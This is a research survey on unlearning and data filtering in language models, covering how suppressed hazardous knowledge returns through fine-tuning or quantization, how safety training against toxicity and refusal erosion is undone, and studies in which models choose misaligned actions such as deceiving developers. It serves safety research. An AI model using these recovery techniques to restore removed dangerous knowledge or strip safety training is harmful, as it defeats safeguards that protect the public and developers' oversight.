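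NPO protected little better than ascent in either test, although its weaker push had looked like an advantage in tests without fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also found that penalizing for longer made suppressed book titles harder to recover from a model trained on TOFU. A developer could keep penalizing until recovery became difficult, but prolonged ascent also leads to collapse.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used ascent, NPO and RMU to suppress facts about celebrities in two models of 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model separately on a tenth of the suppressed facts and on 1,000 unrelated examples of following instructions. The table gives the percentage of the other suppressed facts that the models answered correctly afterwards.

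| Method | Llama-3.2: some suppressed facts | Llama-3.2: unrelated examples | Qwen-2.5: some suppressed facts | Qwen-2.5: unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 68 | 17 | 53 | 64 |
| Gradient difference | 48 | 33 | 28 | 23 |
| NPO | 18 | 19 | 23 | 18 |
| RMU | 53 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

The researchers stopped each penalty when accuracy reached 33 percent, the level of random guessing, yet they report a starting accuracy of zero, apparently because they counted only the questions that the suppressed model answered wrongly. Almost any change to a model would turn some of those wrong guesses into right ones, so a recovery of 15 or 20 percent may involve no returning knowledge. The recoveries above 50 percent, including both results for ascent after training on some of the facts, are well beyond what guessing would give.

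NPO looks better in the tests by Yang and colleagues than in those by Hu and colleagues, but its advantage depended on the model. When Yang's group fine-tuned on 30 percent of the suppressed facts, recovery after NPO stayed at 19 percent in the Llama model but rose to 48 percent in the Qwen model.

None of these experiments tested unlikelihood, but the earlier two-token example gives a rough idea. Ordinary training on a token exactly reverses ascent on it, so undoing an ascent run with a total step size of 100 takes another 100. Unlikelihood training with the same total step size lowers the token's probability from 0.5 to only about 0.005, and ordinary training then restores it with a total step size of about 3.

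Unlikelihood training therefore seems to offer little protection against someone who fine-tunes on the penalized text itself. The example leaves out the shared parameters of a real model, which can make relearning faster or slower, so this conclusion needs a direct test.

### Why the knowledge comes back

The usual explanation is that a penalty masks knowledge but leaves most of it in the parameters. Hu and colleagues illustrated this with a Llama-2-7B model that had memorized long lists of common names, in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony". They suppressed the lists until the model never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on portions of the lists that ended at "Anthony". The model began to produce the pair again, although the fine-tuning text never contained it.

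A penalty lowers the probability of each name in its context, but it does not necessarily break the link between them. If the link survives, the second name returns once the first becomes likely again. A stronger link made the pair much more likely to return. After the longest fine-tuning, the pair returned in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23 percent of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

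The content of the fine-tuning text also affected recovery. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of female names did so in 20 percent of tests, and gibberish did so in 9 percent. If dangerous knowledge behaves similarly, the facts that many documents connect to ordinary science will be the easiest to recover.

Yang and colleagues looked for masked knowledge inside the network. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation h by the rate at which the probability P of the unwanted answer changes with that activation:

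A = h · ∂P/∂h.

A neuron's value is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. If a penalty erased knowledge, the positive values should shrink, but in most of the models they shrank less than the negative values grew. The penalties seemed to work mainly by making neurons oppose the answer, while many of the neurons that supported it stayed active. Later training can weaken this opposition without teaching the fact again.

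Scores like these are only local estimates of what a neuron does. Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test by preventing the opposing neurons from appearing. They added a term to gradient difference that discourages negative values from changing, which forces the penalty to act on the supporting neurons instead. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the facts, recovery fell from 48 to 15 percent in the Llama model and from 28 to 5 percent in the Qwen model. This makes it more likely that opposing neurons are a cause of fast relearning.

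Knowledge can also return without any training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods, including ascent, NPO and RMU, and found them all vulnerable to at least some techniques that add no new information. One is quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory. Developers keep the changes from a penalty small to protect the model's general ability. If a weight rounds to the same number before and after the change, rounding removes the penalty's effect. Quantization uses no fine-tuning text, so the recovered knowledge can only have come from the model.

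### Copying the behavior into a new network

Suppressed knowledge can remain in a model's parameters, but a developer can replace those parameters by training a new network. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted skill in a finished model, using gradient difference, RMU or a method that pushes predictions on the forget set toward a uniform guess. They then trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, a procedure called distillation. The new network learns only from those outputs, so it has no direct access to knowledge that remains in the old parameters.

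In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the distilled models relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the suppressed models they had imitated. Some relearned it nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the initial suppression was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with only 62 percent accuracy on the wanted skills and 7 percent on the unwanted ones, and its distilled copy was less resistant to relearning than the others.

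The advantage over filtering is that the first step needs labels for less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining text, rather than the whole corpus. The new network can then train on unlabeled text, including Korean, because it learns very little from the suppressed model's predictions on Korean. The disadvantage is having to train another network.

To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model's parameters θ instead of discarding them:

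θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α runs from 0 for the suppressed model to 1 for a network that keeps nothing of the old parameters. They then used distillation to repair the damage. Higher values of α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest settings, this method matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute that retraining would have taken.

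The results were weaker on a realistic task. Applied to WMDP knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by about 5 percent on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but the method remains unproven on dangerous knowledge in a model of normal quality. The most likely users are developers who already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, since they would only need to add the suppression step.

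### Losses meant to resist relearning

Other researchers keep the original network and change the loss. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". Their loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions. They also use it to keep the model's answers on the retain set close to the original ones.

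Let q be the probability of the next token of the refusal. The ordinary loss pushes on the logits with a total strength of 2(1 − q), while their loss pushes with a strength of

q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q).

At q = 0.001, the ordinary loss has a strength of 2.0 and the new loss 0.007. At q = 0.5, the strengths are 1.0 and 0.27. The ordinary loss is strongest at the start, when the refusal is improbable and the retain term, which is zero for an unchanged model, does not yet counteract it. The new loss starts weak, so it and the retain term can grow together, and the developer can train for longer without ruining the model.

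The test used 100 questions about five historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. A fact counted as forgotten only if Llama-3.2-3B did not give it in response to any wording of the question. By this standard, the original model could give 76 percent of the facts. The table shows the percentage it could give after 400 steps of suppression and after later fine-tuning.

| Method | Suppressed | Fine-tuned on unrelated text | Fine-tuned on retain set |
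|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| Refusal with ordinary loss | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| Refusal with Jensen-Shannon loss | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last result depended on how long the suppression ran. When it ran for 200 steps instead of 400, fine-tuning on the retain set brought back 23 percent of the facts, about the same as with RMU. The attack in the table also didn't use the forget set. In a stronger test, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the suppressed facts from two subjects and tested it on those from the other three. It answered 5 percent correctly after 200 steps and 15 percent after 1,000, so its resistance weakened slowly. Rounding the weights did not bring the facts back.

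This is the strongest result here for a method that keeps the original parameters. But a hundred isolated facts are much less to suppress than a field of science, and the longest attack ran for a tenth as many steps as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

Xiao and colleagues trace fast relearning to the directions in which a model's activations vary. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation on the forget set. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. Changes along the minor directions were smaller, but fine-tuning reversed less of them.

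A simplified model of training explains the difference. If σ² is the variance along a direction, the share of the change that T steps of fine-tuning reverse is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 95 percent of the change along the first, it has reversed only 3 percent along the second. Dominant directions are common to many texts, so training on almost any related text restores them.

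The method subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the suppression loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones. Adding it to RMU made little difference on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 54 percent with it and 55 percent without, compared with 58 percent in the original model.

It helped more when combined with a related technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. With a different suppression loss, this combination reduced accuracy after fine-tuning from 37 to 32 percent on cybersecurity and from 30 to 26 percent on biology, where guessing gives 25 percent. The model lost little general knowledge.

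Xiao and colleagues emphasize the gap between accuracy before and after fine-tuning, which the new method reduced from 17 to 6 points on cybersecurity. About half of that reduction came from a higher starting accuracy. Without the method, the suppressed model scored 20 percent before fine-tuning, which is below chance, so part of its "recovery" was only a return to guessing. Accuracy after fine-tuning is more informative, and the new method lowered it by about 6 points.

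### When a model relearns little because it has collapsed

A low score after fine-tuning can also mean the model no longer works. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 suppression methods to WMDP knowledge, then gave nearly all of the resulting models the same short fine-tuning on 50 forget-set documents. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The ascent method included a KL term.

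| Method | Biology: suppressed | Biology: fine-tuned | General: suppressed | General: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 25 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 24 | 26 |
| NPO | 53 | 69 | 63 | 65 |
| RMU | 33 | 69 | 65 | 65 |
| No suppression | 70 | – | 66 | – |

The model treated with ascent was guessing on every subject, before and after the fine-tuning, which is why ascent looks like the most durable method in the table if only the biology scores are considered. RMU and NPO left a working model, and fine-tuning on just 50 documents restored its biology scores almost completely.

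TRIAGE also includes a way to detect this kind of damage without fine-tuning. It measures how sensitive the model is to each parameter by averaging the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, then compares these sensitivities before and after suppression. On ordinary Wikipedia text, ascent changed them by 15 percent and RMU by 0.2 percent. A large change on text unrelated to the forget set is a warning sign of collapse, though a simple test of general knowledge gives the same warning here.

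A collapse in general knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will resist relearning either. In Zephyr-7B, ascent also reduced general knowledge to the level of guessing, yet the short fine-tuning raised accuracy on the suppressed subjects by 17 percentage points. Hu and colleagues also saw Zephyr-7B's answers recover after ascent.

Most methods showed almost no recovery in Qwen3-32B because their settings had barely changed the model, so there was little to relearn. After gradient ascent, for example, the model still answered about 83 percent of the biology questions correctly.

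## Toxicity and refusal: when a model benefits from having seen bad data

Deleting harmful training data holds up well against later fine-tuning when the target is a body of facts. The case for deletion is weaker when the target is a behavior, such as writing insults or complying with dangerous requests. Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that filtering out toxic text made a model worse at recognizing toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Later experiments suggest that a model trained on little toxic text may also be harder to steer away from toxicity.

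### Pretraining on 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained OLMo 1B models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, in shares from 0 to 25 percent, and kept the amount of clean text constant. They trained two models at each share.

The models became steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, and a moderate share improved their general knowledge. They also wrote more toxic text as the share rose, up to 20 percent.

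The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic with ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, DPO on general preference data, a prompt asking for respectful output, and steering. For steering, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each attention head's activations to separate toxic from harmless text. While the model was writing, they shifted the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity.

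The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan text. ToxiGen contains prompts about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic endings. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% |
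|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

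Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10 percent of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the clean model.

### Whether a clearer representation explains the benefit

Li and colleagues propose that toxic data gives the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

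Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length one. If toxicity is strongly entangled with other concepts, shifting the activations away from it also disturbs those concepts.

They first tested this in a toy transformer that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data had unusually high entanglement, which fell toward the average of about 0.8 as the researchers added examples of them.

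The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean model. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters more for steering because steering acts on only 30 of the model's 384 heads. More accurate probes show that toxicity is easier to detect inside the model, but not that it overlaps less with other concepts.

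Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model but by only 0.28 in the clean one. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the 4chan model, the opposite should happen, because steering would do less harm to the rest of the model. The same setting may shift the activations further in one model than in the other, so comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one gave losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RTP, at 14.3 against 13.3.

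The DPO results are better evidence that toxic data can help. Toxicity on RTP was less than half that of the clean model, and the loss was only 0.02 higher. But DPO doesn't use the probes, so this result doesn't show that a clearer representation is the reason.

Incoherent text can also receive a low score from an automatic toxicity measure. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity from about 14 to 25, so some of the reduction in measured toxicity may come from less coherent writing. The researchers also searched for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded on 46 percent of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model. With so few prompts, chance could explain that difference.

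The experiment was also small. A 10 percent share of 4chan text was roughly 2 billion tokens, which would be only 0.2 percent of a trillion-token corpus. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the amount, so a developer with a large corpus can't assume that 10 percent is right, or that adding any 4chan text is necessary. Li and colleagues recommend finding the share by experiment.

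### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the subject matter of a harmful page without keeping the page. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues rated web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and used a language model to rewrite pages rated 1 to 3 to explain the risks or the history. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into educational texts about ethics.

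After pretraining, the researchers instruction-tuned each model on data that included refusals, and all the models then complied with few harmful requests. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics, which nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's compliance rate. The table shows the rates after this fine-tuning, without the warning tags that the researchers tested separately.

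| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8 |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8 |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |

Deleting every page with any sign of harm gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But deletion was only five points worse than no treatment. The larger improvements came from adding text that demonstrates good behavior, which is different from exposing the model to bad behavior. The compliance rate also counts a harmful request as answered even if the answer is useless, so it can't show whether deletion removed dangerous knowledge.

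*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested when to introduce the altered text. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe pages for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 percent of training and including the rewritten pages and refusals for the rest. Before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe pages was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing the altered text about 20 percent of the way through training gave the best results with ordinary sampling.

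Training only on safe pages seems to have kept the model from learning some harmless facts too. It answered 6 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 12.7 percent for the model trained on altered text from the start. Their average scores over seven tests differed by only about one point.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes to separate safe from harmful text inside each model. The probes worked better when the altered text began earlier, especially when it carried warning tags. This fits the idea that exposure gives the model a clearer representation of harm. But the models with the clearest representation were not the safest under ordinary sampling, and did best when the developer used that representation during generation to discard continuations likely to lead to a warning tag. A clear representation may help mainly when a later method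 uses it.

Less text may be enough if it comes late in pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose last 500 million pretraining tokens were either ordinary web text or text about safety, then gave both the same further training. On one set of unsafe prompts, the measured erosion of refusal was 51 with web text and 36 with safety text. A single pass over 219 million tokens of safety text did equally well on those prompts.

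### Text about misbehaving AI

The same question arises for text about AI itself. The web contains many stories and essays in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compares deleting such text with adding better examples.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they used a keyword filter to remove about 9 percent of the data, including most discussion of AI, and replaced it with other web text. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly.

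The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the developers. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after fine-tuning on instructions and preferences. The test after fine-tuning used a system prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

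| Pretraining data | Covered: before | Covered: after | Textbook: before | Textbook: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 34 | 40 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 28 | 22 | 23 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 51 | 21 | 40 | 15 |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

Filtering alone substantially reduced misaligned choices before the later training, so deletion does affect behavior. Good examples reduced them much further. With good examples already in the data, adding the filter lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the covered questions by only another five points before the later training and two points after it.

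Adding the good examples after pretraining also worked. The researchers trained a pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them from good examples. After the same instruction and preference training, the model chose the misaligned action on 9 percent of the covered questions, the same as when the examples had been present throughout. Unlike deletion, this method is available to a developer who discovers the problem only after pretraining.

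The model given bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the unfiltered one, as the 4chan results would predict. But when the bad examples appeared only near the end of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices about 42 percent of the time after later training, which was worse than with no added examples. Tice and colleagues also found that misaligned choices by the model given bad examples throughout fell sharply early in the last stage of pretraining, while it was still being trained on them, and they could not explain why. Developers would be unwise to add bad examples on the basis of this experiment.

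The test questions also resembled the training text, since both described an AI making an explicit choice in a high-stakes scenario. Fictional stories about well-behaved AI resembled the questions less and helped much less. Choosing the right option in a short question is also easier than behaving well over a long task. Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

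### Whether suppressed toxicity returns

These results concern pretraining data, but developers more often reduce toxicity after pretraining, with preference training such as DPO. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines what this training does inside GPT-2 medium, a small early model.

They trained it on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit extreme toxicity, its average score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. They then looked at the model's feed-forward layers, whose output for an input x is

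Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines how strongly the neuron responds, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the model's activations. The function σ keeps the response close to zero when x · kᵢ is negative. Some value vectors make swear words more likely.

DPO barely changed these vectors. Many small changes elsewhere shifted x so that the toxic neurons responded less. Lee and colleagues reversed the effect by multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which returned toxicity to 0.458 without increasing perplexity. The model had kept its ability to write toxic text, which preference training had only bypassed.

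*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that damping a few toxic neurons only partly explains how DPO reduces toxicity. Developers therefore shouldn't expect to make a model safe by removing a handful of neurons. Editing a model's weights can reverse DPO's effect, but this doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested this more directly in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. They took six models released by Google, Meta and Microsoft and fine-tuned each for one pass over Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs on 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke toxicity.

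| Model | Pretrained only | After the developer's tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Toxicity increased in every model except Llama-2-7B. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, it returned almost to the level of the pretrained model. In Gemma-2B, it rose well above that level, so the fine-tuning must have done more than undo the developer's work. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on Dolly would have been a useful control, because it would have shown how much toxicity Dolly produces when there is nothing to undo.

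The developers used a mixture of tuning methods, so the results don't show how toxicity suppressed by unlikelihood or gradient ascent would respond to harmless fine-tuning. They show that such fine-tuning can restore a behavior without supplying examples of it. The same can happen in models with private weights. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), GPT-4o-mini produced a death threat against a voter after it was fine-tuned on Dolly, while the original model had not.

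Refusal and toxicity don't always change together. Hawkins and colleagues also tested versions of the models that other people had modified to refuse less. One version of Llama-2-7B gave toxic outputs on 10 percent of prompts, but one of Gemma-2-2B did so on only 0.8 percent. Testing refusals alone would therefore be a poor way to predict toxicity.

Training on bad advice can bring out toxic behavior more directly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature associated with a toxic persona. Artificially activating this feature in the original model lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice therefore pushes the model toward activating the feature, even if the advice contains no insults. Dolly is not a set of bad advice, so this doesn't explain its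 effect.

### Facts that a model lacks and behavior it can assemble

O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models strongly resisted relearning dangerous biology, offer a hypothesis that would reconcile these findings. They suggest that deletion works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for propensities such as toxicity or compliance, which don't require such knowledge.

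The difference lies in what the model would have to work out for itself. Suppose a laboratory procedure has ten settings, each with 20 plausible values. A model that has never read the procedure and can't derive any of the settings has about one chance in 10 trillion of guessing them all. An insult needs only common words, a target and a hostile tone. Deleting the most abusive pages removes examples that combine these, but each still appears in novels, news reports and arguments.

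*Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence for this. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All the models, including the filtered one, then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The filtered model had read very little about misbehaving AI but presumably a great deal about misbehaving people. The good examples didn't prevent the effect either, so both approaches have this weakness.

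Harmless fine-tuning, by contrast, barely changed how often the models made misaligned choices, whatever their pretraining data. Tice and colleagues trained them on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Behavior learned in pretraining can therefore survive later training, which counts against a simple rule that knowledge stays deleted and behavior always returns.

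Two other findings limit the hypothesis. Filtering often reduces unwanted behavior, as it did here and in the toxicity experiments of Korbak and colleagues and of Coalson and colleagues. A model also doesn't always need to have read about a subject to learn to refuse questions on it, as Rathi and Radford found in their token-replacement experiments on medicine.

The contrast between knowledge and behavior may also come partly from how researchers measure them. Tests of dangerous knowledge measure whether a model can give a correct answer, while tests of refusal measure whether it tries to answer. A model trained on filtered data could agree to explain how to make a weapon and then give useless instructions. It would be rated safe on the first kind of test and unsafe on the second, even though deletion had worked equally well in both cases.

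A fairer comparison would apply the relearning test used for medicine and biology to toxicity. Researchers would fine-tune a model trained on almost no toxic text and count the toxic tokens it needed to become as abusive as the unfiltered baseline. If the hypothesis is right, that number should be small even when the filter misses almost nothing.

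## Penalizing the deleted documents during pretraining

When a classifier marks documents as harmful, a developer can remove them from the ordinary training data and still use some of them as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, does this with medical documents, applying gradient ascent to the most medical of them at intervals during pretraining. In models of up to about a billion parameters, this made medicine much slower to relearn than deletion alone did.

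### The procedure

Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to score every document in FineWeb-Edu for medical content, then removed the highest-scoring documents until they had deleted 20 percent of all tokens. On test documents, this cutoff caught 99 percent of the medical ones, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

The penalty applied only to the highest-ranked documents, which made up 5 percent of all tokens. About 94 percent of these documents were medical, but they included only half of all the medical documents. The threshold is stricter than the one for deletion because training against a harmless document is worse than losing it.

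Pretraining then repeats a cycle:

1. Take one gradient ascent step on a batch from the forget set, at c times the current learning rate.
2. Take 50 ordinary steps on the filtered corpus.

The multiplier c was 5 in the three smaller models and 3 in the largest. The optimizers largely normalize the gradient, so the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate. The total length of the penalty steps is therefore roughly a tenth that of the ordinary steps, or 6 percent in the largest model. That model took about 1,260 penalty steps during pretraining on about 20 billion tokens. The penalty added about 2 percent to the compute.

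### How much longer relearning took

Glarou and Jaggi compared DETER with document filtering alone, token filtering that replaces medical tokens, and RMU. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning on PubMed papers each model needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on such papers.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
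|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

RMU did slightly better than filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's study because they applied it to a model already trained on filtered data. It did worse than filtering in other studies, which used it as a replacement.

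The ratios in the last column are imprecise because each fine-tuning step used about 41,000 tokens and the filtered models caught up after only two or three steps. If the largest filtered model had needed one more step, its ratio would have been about 15 instead of 20. The rise in DETER's resistance from 0.39 to 2.09 million tokens is more reliable, but the larger models were also pretrained on more tokens. DETER's resistance roughly kept pace with model size, although it fell from 0.017 percent of pretraining tokens in the smallest model to 0.010 percent in the largest. The resistance from filtering did not keep pace, falling from 0.006 to 0.0005 percent.

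The next table shows side effects in the largest model before fine-tuning, measured as increases in loss over the unfiltered baseline. For the questions, the loss is on each token of the correct answer.

| Test | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| General questions | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Biology questions | +0.44 | +1.01 | +1.13 | +0.59 |
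| Medical questions | +1.27 | +3.04 | +4.69 | +4.09 |

An increase of 4.09 means that a typical token of a correct medical answer had about a sixtieth of the probability it had under the baseline. For biology, the increase of 0.59 leaves 55 percent of the probability, and most of that drop came from the filter. The smaller models were less selective. At 113 million parameters, the penalty doubled the harm to biology questions, from 0.49 with filtering alone to 1.01. That model's loss also rose slightly more on biology abstracts than on PubMed papers.

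Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models to 8 and 16 million tokens. The DETER models scored lower on medical questions than the filtered models throughout, but by the end they scored no lower than the models trained with token filtering. An attacker who continued that long would therefore have gained about as much from either. Nobody has yet combined the penalty with token filtering, which would be the obvious next experiment.

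### Separate optimizer states

One detail of the procedure turned out to matter a great deal. Optimizers such as AdamW don't follow the latest gradient g directly. For each parameter they keep a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,  θ ← θ − ηm/√v.

These averages are the optimizer's state, and if the penalty and ordinary training share it, each distorts the other's steps. With β₁ = 0.9, a common value, the ascent gradient contributes only a tenth of m in its own step, and the rest comes from earlier, mostly ordinary gradients. The other nine tenths of the ascent gradient's weight carries over into the ordinary steps that follow.

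Sharing v can also make the penalty's updates too large. Suppose a parameter's gradient is usually about 0.01 in ordinary training but 0.1 in a penalty step. With β₂ = 0.95, dividing by a shared √v makes the penalty's change to that parameter about four times as large as dividing by a √v computed only from penalty steps.

DETER therefore keeps two states for the same parameters. Glarou and Jaggi tested this choice at nearly equal general loss, using milder penalties than in most of their main runs.

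| Model | States | Biology loss | PubMed loss | Relearning tokens relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M, Muon | Separate | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66 |
| 113M, Muon | Shared | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62 |
| 113M, AdamW | Separate | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93 |
| 113M, AdamW | Shared | +14.13 | +13.83 | 1.79 |
| 224M, AdamW | Separate | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35 |
| 224M, AdamW | Shared | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47 |

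The models with shared states did far worse on biology than a uniform guess over 100,000 tokens, which has a loss of about 11.5. They also seemed to have forgotten more medicine, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. In a 113-million-parameter model, separating only the running average m and sharing v badly damaged general performance, so both averages have to be separate. Muon, the optimizer used for the main models, keeps only one running average for most weights.

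The idea of keeping separate optimizer states comes from post-hoc suppression. *DualOptim* (2025) used separate momentum terms for forgetting and retaining because their gradients differed in size and were only weakly correlated. *SAUL* (2026) keeps two complete AdamW states for similar reasons, while *DualOptim+* (2026) combines a shared state with a separate correction for each objective. Glarou and Jaggi did not test this combination in pretraining.

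A second state increases the memory needed for parameters, gradients and optimizer averages by about 50 percent with AdamW, and by about a third with Muon in large models.

### Other losses and narrower targets

Six penalties did worse than plain ascent in the 113-million-parameter model. Some of them flatten the model's predictions. Others train the model to imitate a weaker predictor of medical text, either a small model trained on the filtered corpus or an early copy of the model itself.

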